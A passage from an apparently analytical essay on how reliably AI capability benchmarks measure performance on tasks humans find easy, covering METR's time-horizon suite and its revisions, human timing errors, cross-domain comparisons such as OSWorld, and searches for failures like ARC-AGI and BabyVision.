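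The quality of SWAA matters much more for a claim about short tasks than for the trend in time horizons. Horizons grew more than 3,000-fold over the period, so an error at one end has little effect on the trend, but faulty tasks in SWAA directly distort the success rate on it. One faulty task out of 66 changes that rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the 1% failure rate that a 99% claim allows.

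SWAA needed tasks that could measure GPT-2, so it was limited to tasks GPT-2 could attempt. GPT-2 could only read and write text, which ruled out quick tasks that involve looking at a picture or clicking through a program. In Meng's terms, this would create a positive correlation between whether a task is in the sample and whether a model can do it. That does no harm when comparing GPT-2 with its successors on the same questions, but it makes a high score much less informative about other tasks that take people half a minute.

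### The 2026 revisions

METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, for a total of 228. The table compares the two versions, assuming that METR kept all 66 SWAA tasks.

| Human time | Tasks in March 2025 | Tasks in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 90 | 131 |
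| 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |

In the revision, METR prioritized long tasks and more than doubled their number. All the additions came from HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute, so none were SWAA-style tasks of a few seconds. The middle of the range grew to 131 tasks. Kwa wants 300 to measure 99% reliability in one time bucket, and 131 is less than half of that even if they all fell within a single doubling of length.

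METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and gave new definitions to 40 others, together nearly a third of the suite. It also gave new human times to 26 tasks, 13 of which were among those it redefined. METR explained that the tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors, or let a model pass without doing the work. Many of the 55 removed or redefined tasks may have produced correct results for most models, and the repairs improved the suite. But Kwa requires label noise far below 1% for a 99% horizon, which would allow a suite of this size no more than one faulty task.

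The revision also showed how much a model's result depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but it attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and called this a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". METR still considered the new suite better overall, and the revised horizons mostly stayed within the original error bars, although those were wide. If someone had used the GPT-4 result in 2025 to argue that the model could do half of all eight-minute tasks, the revised result would no longer have supported the argument.

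A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) found that leaving out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, made little difference to most models' 50% horizons but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. The reduction was due to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which METR thought were legitimate.

In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the revised suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass too many tasks for it to measure them well. METR concluded that it needed longer tasks. Longer tasks make sense for tracking the strongest models, but developing them takes effort away from the short tasks needed to test the broad claim.

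The next update followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on how well public models do work relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

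On this account, the November additions don't strengthen the evidence on quick tasks. But the philosophy result illustrates that a task can be hard for models because it needs judgment, not because it is long. A philosopher may need only a few minutes to judge a short argument. Whether such a task counts as easy for people depends on whether skilled people reliably agree on the answer, and philosophers often disagree.

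### Does length determine success?

GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours fit badly with the premise that a model's chance of success depends only on task length. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every one of these tasks and its runs were independent, all six runs would give the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. METR found that they did on about two-thirds.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. They grouped each model's runs by task and counted how often every run in a group had the same result. Some agreement is inevitable, since a strong model will nearly always succeed at an easy task. If a model's success rate depended only on task length and its runs were independent, about 60% of the groups should have been unanimous, but 83% were. Real models therefore resemble Model A, which always failed to read the clock, more than a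 simple reading of METR's curve would suggest. A broken task or a missing tool may explain some consistent failures, but there are clearly many tasks that a given model can do and many others of similar length that it can't.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that are common in real work and rare in tests, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, but a model could still do well on a clean ten-minute task and badly on a messy one.

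Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. They started with a version of METR's curve that uses the same steepness for every model:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and, as in METR's formula, t is the human time and β is the steepness. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Lengthening a task from 3 to 30 minutes lowers the log-odds as much as lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both changes multiply the length by ten.

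They then replaced log₂ t with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), that all the models share. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made from several pieces. It can be steep in one range of lengths and flat in another, but it can never go down, so longer tasks can't be easier on average.

Their fuller version uses item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty θ, which the statisticians estimate mainly from which models succeed at it:

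θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect lets related tasks be harder or easier together, and the task effect lets each task differ in difficulty from others of the same length and family. The log-odds of success are then α − βθ. A separate parameter lets repeated runs of a model on the same task agree more often than independent runs would.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. To test whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AI models the improvement was too uncertain to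 distinguish from zero.

The flat stretch makes success on half-hour tasks weaker evidence for the broad claim, because a model that does well on them may not be nearly perfect on three-minute tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 30-minute tasks. With a straight line and a β of 0.6, it would succeed on 98.5% of three-minute tasks. If the line is flat between the two lengths, it would succeed on only about 90% of them, which means nearly seven times as many failures.

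Most of the evidence for the flat stretch comes from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give almost the same predictions. These models fail few tasks in that range, so there is little data to tell the curves apart, and it is uncertain whether their failures are spread evenly between 2 and 30 minutes. Still, the reanalysis shows that nobody should assume failures disappear as tasks get shorter.

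If tasks of 3 and 10 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, a small change in a model's results can move its 50% point a long way along the flat part of the curve. This may partly explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed the suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their own estimates of the models' overall ability (α) more closely than they match the horizons from the spline. They suggest that METR may have unintentionally measured general ability on its suite. If so, the horizons rank models well, but the number of minutes given for each model shouldn't be taken too literally.

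Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect horizon estimates at higher reliability levels. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and hard tasks shorten the horizon more than easy ones lengthen it. METR, however, found in its own checks that reasonable alternative curves lengthen the 80% horizon for recent models by up to 100%, because the standard curve gives too much influence to failures on very easy tasks. Moss and METR thus disagree about how to model the results, and even about whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short. An extrapolation from the same data to 99% is bound to be even less certain.

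### Whose minutes

All of this assumes that the human times are right. In *Against the METR Graph* (2026), which Nguyen and Fithian cite, Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. With only a few people per task, one unusually fast or slow person can change the task's measured length considerably. If the whole group is unrepresentative, every length may be wrong in the same direction, and timing more people of the same kind wouldn't help.

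METR accepts much of this. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. He also estimated that using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average length by about 25%. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hired knew less about each task's background than someone who does such work every day. In its small experiment with its own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

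Kwa argues that the trend holds despite such errors. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. He thought it mattered most to time people consistently.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, supports what Kwa expected about the trend. METR's calculation treats every human time as exact. The reanalysis instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. It covered tasks with few attempts, tasks with failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had used an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all the code, so the results need independent checking.

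The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, which would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A line at four minutes could then fall anywhere from about 1 minute 45 seconds to a little over 9 minutes, depending on whose times METR had used.

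The correction for failed attempts makes the models look better, because it implies that the tasks they completed were longer than METR had thought. It doesn't support the claim about human-easy tasks in the same way, because a task that people often fail may need more time than its official length, but it may also be difficult, and then it isn't a human-easy task. People rarely failed SWAA tasks, so the correction should mostly affect HCAST, which supplies all the short tasks that resemble actual jobs.

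ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to check this.

Another defence of METR's graph is that other benchmarks show similar trends. A commenter at Transformer, an AI publication, apparently Witkin himself, replies that these benchmarks share many of METR's weaknesses and are sometimes worse. Many of their human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. Agreement between benchmarks with the same faults would be much weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

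Kwa and colleagues at METR found a problem of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. Its labellers estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. Compared with the times of METR's own contractors, these estimates were too low, particularly for the easiest tasks. Some of this gap is expected, because the contractors didn't know the code. Still, a benchmark with estimated times can contain many "quick" tasks that wouldn't be quick for a skilled person seeing the code for the first time.

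## The same measurement in other domains

METR's horizons come from one collection of mostly software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that another reasonable collection could have produced very different horizons. On METR's chart at the time, GPT-4's 50% mark was four minutes. Marcus and Davis thought someone could probably assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each set right.

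Marcus and Davis considered it absurd to say that OpenAI's o3 could do all tasks that take people 1.7 hours, which was its horizon on METR's chart. They argued that human time depends on many things that may not matter to a model. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. Ordinary software has counted words almost flawlessly for decades, while early versions of GPT made mistakes on passages of a dozen words. Time can also vary enormously for the same kind of work. Bob Dylan wrote some of his songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

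They didn't build the two sets, so their 30 seconds and 20 minutes are a guess. They also argued that nobody can use the graph to predict anything, which doesn't follow from the guess alone. If horizons differed between sets but grew at the same rate in all of them, the trend would still be informative. Their two lengths differ by a factor of 40, whereas METR's revision of its own suite changed GPT-4's horizon by a factor of about 2.4. Comparing whole domains is a way to find out whether 40-fold gaps exist.

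### METR's comparison of domains

METR made such a comparison in July 2025. It mostly used existing benchmarks with public scores for many strong models, and looked for a way to determine how long the benchmarks' tasks take people. METR counted nine benchmarks, although its appendix covers eleven data sources, including its own suite.

| Source | What it tests | Where METR got the human times |
|---|---|---|
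| METR's own suite | Software and research tasks | Mostly timed professionals |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A METR researcher's typical times on similar problems |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The same researcher's times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | A US school mathematics contest | An estimate of how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions |
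| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Use of desktop programs | Lengths of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Use of websites | Records of human attempts |
| RLBench | Simulated robotics | Lengths of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

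Only some of these times were measured, and two of them depend on how fast one person, Thomas Kwa, solves problems. METR warned that any single benchmark's result is noisy. For OSWorld, MATH and AIME, it divided the human time by the human success rate, which gives the total time spent if people try the task one after another until somebody succeeds. METR doesn't do this for its own suite.

Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR could estimate both the horizon and the steepness β in its logistic formula. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For these, METR assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the formula's average prediction matched the model's score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

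The shortcut is fairly safe for scores near 50% but unreliable for very high or very low ones, where the horizon depends heavily on the assumed β. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes two minutes and a model passes 75% of them. With a β of 0.6 its horizon is about 7 minutes, but with a β of 0.3 it is 25 minutes. If the model passes exactly half, the horizon is two minutes whatever β is. When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two.

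### Domains where length hardly matters

A horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder, so METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis when more than half the models had a β below 0.25.

Video-MME shows why the rule is needed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of the questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, yet the model got nearly one in five questions wrong on the shortest videos. Part of the problem is that people can skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they take to answer. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a question depends on. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent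 with no effect.

The rule makes sense for estimating horizons, but it limits what the study can show about coverage because it removes the domains in which a model is hardly more likely to succeed on a short task than on a long one. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and β is 0.6, it should succeed on 99.3% of one-minute tasks. With a β of 0.25, just enough to pass METR's test, it should succeed on only 94.6%, so it would fail more than seven times as often. In the domains METR left out, where β is lower still, a model with the same success rate on one-hour tasks would fail even more of the one-minute tasks.

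METR also dropped a few individual results for the same reason, since the link between task length and success can weaken for strong models, as it did on GPQA Diamond. METR couldn't check this link for benchmarks with only an overall score, so for computer use it assumed that shorter tasks are easier for models. Its planned experiments include getting task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench to see how strongly length and difficulty are correlated.

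### How far apart the horizons were

The best models up to March 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Those domains include most of what AI companies like to report, and METR's own suite was in the middle of the group. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena. Kwa repeated this 2025 comparison in METR's January 2026 note and attributed the gap partly to poor perception.

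Poor perception is a plausible explanation for models' failures on OSWorld, where they mostly work from pictures of the screen. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of 550 sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. People click on the correct button without thinking, so clicking adds almost nothing to the time they need for a task. But inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the page's underlying structure as text.

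Chess is a more extreme case in the other direction. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chess programs had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and have horizons of decades now. Epoch AI thought the modern figure was probably false, though nobody has evidence of how well people play with decades to think. Some researchers once regarded chess as a good proxy for progress towards general intelligence, and Epoch asked whether the present focus on self-contained software tasks is another case of this.

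### OSWorld, a test of quick computer tasks

OSWorld is the best-documented case of short tasks outside METR's original frame. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on a computer running Linux, though evaluators may leave out the eight that need Google Drive. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. Another is to fill the background of a picture with green, which takes six clicks or keystrokes, the median for the whole set. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a median human time of about 112 seconds and a human success rate of about 73%, while the best system completed 42.5% of the tasks.

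Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the METR study that reported almost 100% success on tasks under four minutes. On OSWorld, however, it scored 35.8% in July 2025, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The median OSWorld task counts as about two and a half minutes long after METR's adjustment for human failures. At that length, METR's formula predicts a success rate of about 93%, given the model's 50-minute horizon and a β of 0.6.

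Not every OSWorld task is human-easy, since people failed more than a quarter of them. The people were college students, and some were probably learning unfamiliar programs as they went. Some instructions were also ambiguous. But this doesn't rescue the broad claim. Even if every task Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed was one that people also passed, it failed about half the tasks that people completed. (This assumes that the human success rate still applied in July 2025, after the benchmark's creators had revised it.)

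Models have improved greatly since then. On August 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, both without a separate channel for running code. A system that combines models with code reached 90.2% in July. Epoch's forecast of scores above 85% by the end of 2025 was about seven months too early. The best verified result that year was 72.6%.

The 42.5% from early 2025 isn't strictly comparable with these scores. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced repairs in July 2025 to address more than 300 reported problems, such as websites that had changed and scoring scripts that rejected valid solutions. The best model without extra coding tools scored 43.9% on the repaired version that month, so comparing 43.9% with 86.0% is fairer. XLANG carried over the human figure of about 72% from the original study, so these scores alone don't show that models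 now beat people on the same tasks.

Even the fairer comparison has weaknesses. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI found that XLANG had changed about 10% of the instructions again after July 2025. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with short programs. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets through code, although its setup included no tool for running code. Some of the progress may therefore come from better programming, which METR's suite already measured.

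An 86% score leaves about 50 of the 361 tasks unsolved. Epoch judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks, or roughly 36, have serious errors. In the most favorable case, Claude Fable 5 failed all of those and the rest were sound, which means it failed about 4% of the valid tasks. But some of the faulty scoring scripts are too lenient, so they may have counted other failures as successes. The official result also comes from a single run, so some of the failures may be one-off mistakes. The result is far better than in 2025, but it doesn't support a claim of 99% coverage even for this set of tasks.

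Other measurements also suggest that problems remain. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to check whether models met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and Dong still found mistaken clicks among the failures across models. A lower score for the process doesn't prove that the final results were wrong, since a model may reach the right result by an unexpected route. But the process would still matter to someone who has to watch the model work or repair what it changed along the way.

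METR's score for short tasks could not have shown most of this history. The score was already close to 100% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was failing most of OSWorld, so it had almost no room to rise as computer use improved.

### Making coffee

Kwa's note gives a much shorter horizon, only about two minutes, for making coffee in the real world with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025. The figure apparently comes from the discussion of an informal experiment by philh in the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. In his London flat, philh acted as the model's body, sending it photographs and following its instructions. Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a mug for a coffee press, and picked out cocoa powder as instant coffee when a jar of real instant coffee was next to it.

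A commenter counted three mistakes that would have ruined the task without human help, and guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes to do it in an unfamiliar kitchen. That is one failure per 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance of lasting t minutes without one is exp(−t/2.3), which falls to 50% at 1.6 minutes. The commenter gave a 95% interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes for that 50% time and called the data "extremely bad".

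This was one attempt in one kitchen, and the comparison with a person isn't quite fair. Making coffee is easy for people, but directing someone else from still photographs may not be. Several readers doubted that it would be, and nobody tested a human in Claude's role.

Readers who repeated the experiment with newer models got mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro did well in a smaller, tidier flat, and GPT-5.5 needed six minutes and made at most one real mistake. Another reader reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly. One of the models repeatedly told the reader to press something that wasn't the power button, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. Fable 5 scored 86% on OSWorld, so if the report is accurate, its success on quick computer tasks didn't carry over to that kitchen. But the kitchens and helpers differed, and these anecdotes can't show how often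 any model would fail.

### One horizon for all tasks, or one trend?

The comparison shows that a model doesn't have a single horizon for all tasks. In early 2025, the gap between software and computer use was far larger than the errors METR found in its shortcut. The gap also didn't depend much on the assumed β, because the best OSWorld scores were fairly close to 50%. For the system that scored 42.5%, treating every task as if it had the median length gives a horizon of about 1 minute 50 seconds with a β of 0.6, and about 1 minute 20 seconds with a β of 0.3. Both are a tiny fraction of the software horizons.

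Current scores give a less stable answer. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 gives a horizon of 17 minutes on OSWorld, or 48 minutes if errors make one task in ten impossible to pass. XLANG Lab has a newer benchmark of 108 tasks, which take skilled people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44.33% of them in the results on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which implies a horizon of about 74 minutes. These figures are rough, but they support part of Marcus and Davis's objection, since the same model's 50% horizon differs greatly between two reasonable sets of computer tasks.

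The evidence for similar growth is stronger. METR found that horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were much shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Later OSWorld results fit this pattern. Scores rose from 43.9% to 86.0% in a year, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months if β is 0.6, or every two to six months for β between 0.35 and 1.

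However, METR could only study domains that had benchmarks, and it suspected that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. It noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that its sources mostly leave out. It also had very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up. AI systems have since improved a lot on OSWorld, but it is a public benchmark that a computer can score, so it may not be typical of domains with short horizons.

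## Easy tasks that models fail

OSWorld measured how much of a chosen kind of work models could do. Other researchers look for tasks that ordinary people solve quickly and current models don't, then build a test from them. One reliable failure refutes the claim that a model can do everything people find easy, so a deliberate search is a far more efficient way to refute it than a random sample.

The score on such a test can't show how common failures are, because the authors looked for them. Suppose a model can do 99% of all quick tasks, and the authors are 100 times as likely to pick any given task it fails as any given task it can do. The model will score about 50%. A model that can do only half of all quick tasks would get about the same score on a random sample.

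### Coloured grids

The best-known search of this kind is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describe later editions, and both give the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

In the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects and shapes. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules are more complex and often involve several steps.

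*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them.

ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for an unusually long time. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations, and the best competition result in 2024 was 53.5%. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models, which the foundation tests separately, have since solved nearly all the puzzles in both sets. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

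The foundation attributes much of this progress to models that reason at length before answering. Language models without that ability still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the foundation also believes that the strongest models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent this, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times.

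The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it gave grids of plain integers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but much weaker evidence about how many of its correct answers depended on that, since the foundation itself publishes training puzzles.

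### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine several rules. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

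There are 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. It published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private ones, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but to accept a game, it only required at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it to complete every level. A game that only one person in ten can complete would have a 26% chance of being accepted. Six or more people completed many of the games, but even six in ten is well short of reliable. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score over 90%, but the acceptance rule doesn't guarantee that.

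The games are quick for people who finish them. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes, across 2,893 attempts by 486 people. But a human-easy task is also one that skilled people complete reliably, so a model failing a game that eight out of ten people failed doesn't count against a claim about human-easy tasks. Failing a game that nearly everyone completed would be a better counterexample, but a model's overall score doesn't show how it did on those games.

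The score itself also needs some care. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model earns

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap, or nothing if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores only 25%. This makes it possible for a low score to reflect slow success instead of failure.

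The first models, however, scored low mainly because they failed to complete levels. The foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions, so every completed level earns at least about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at release, at 0.50%, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as they are in the score, and probably fewer.

A model's score also depends on the choice of human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the benchmark's launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. The foundation later changed the baseline to a typical player among those who finished the level, and its revised paper reports 0.50% for the same model.

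### Six months of scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed close to zero for a few months and then rose very quickly. The table gives results from the foundation's standard test and from tests in which the model could use its developer's system for managing long conversations.

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March 2026 release) | 0.50% | – |
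| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

These models are all general-purpose. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, a small neural network trained to predict which actions would change the picture scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Those games were different from the ones in the table, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that part of what made the games hard for commercial models in March was not hard for computers in general.

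ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with the developer's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could complete the games. It now thinks that models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

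Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. A human attempt cost the foundation about $13, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. Kokotajlo's version of t-AGI also requires the AI to be cheaper than a professional, so Astra would still fall short of it on these games.

### Does the failure belong to the model?

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each new picture, passes on its moves, and determines what it can still see of earlier turns. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other harness keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

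OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier example of this effect, in a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed history, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the foundation's later results for Astra are consistent with them.

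A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness removes most of that memory for the model, so a failure there doesn't show that the model couldn't work out the rules. Astra evidently could work them out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its developer's context management, even with its reasoning switched off. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting.

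The standard result still shows a weakness in Astra, whose notes weren't good enough to make up for the lost reasoning. People can also write useful notes for themselves, though this isn't the ability the score seems to measure. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to complete the games under these conditions.

The same cause may explain why, in the standard results, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at the "low" setting. Perhaps without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its reasoning in the visible reply, so more of it carried over to the next turn.

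Some harnesses help because the people who built them already knew the test. Researchers at Duke University built one while they had access to three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The foundation now reports results from both its standard harness and the developers' context management.

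Chollet's distinction also applies to coverage claims. If a general setting removes a failure, the failure counts against the model without that setting, and the claim has to specify the set-up. If only a harness built for the test removes the failure, the model still can't do tasks of that kind unless a person first works out a strategy for the model.

Even the 99.9% score is weak evidence about tasks other than these games. If the 55 semi-private games were a random sample from a long list of similar games, a model that completed all of them could still fail up to 5.3% of the games on that list. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

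### Questions for young children

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the more basic ability to see what small children see. They took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. They made 388 questions of 22 kinds from about 4,000 candidates. In one question, the model must follow three tangled lines from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to the right coloured bins. Others involve counting stacked blocks or finding the piece that completes a pattern. A question went into the test only if two experts agreed on its answer.

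Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average 3-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 20 points behind the 6-year-olds. All the children came from one school population, so the exact ages are only a rough guide. The children had 45 minutes for the 20 questions, an average of at most two and a quarter minutes each, so the questions were quick as well as easy.

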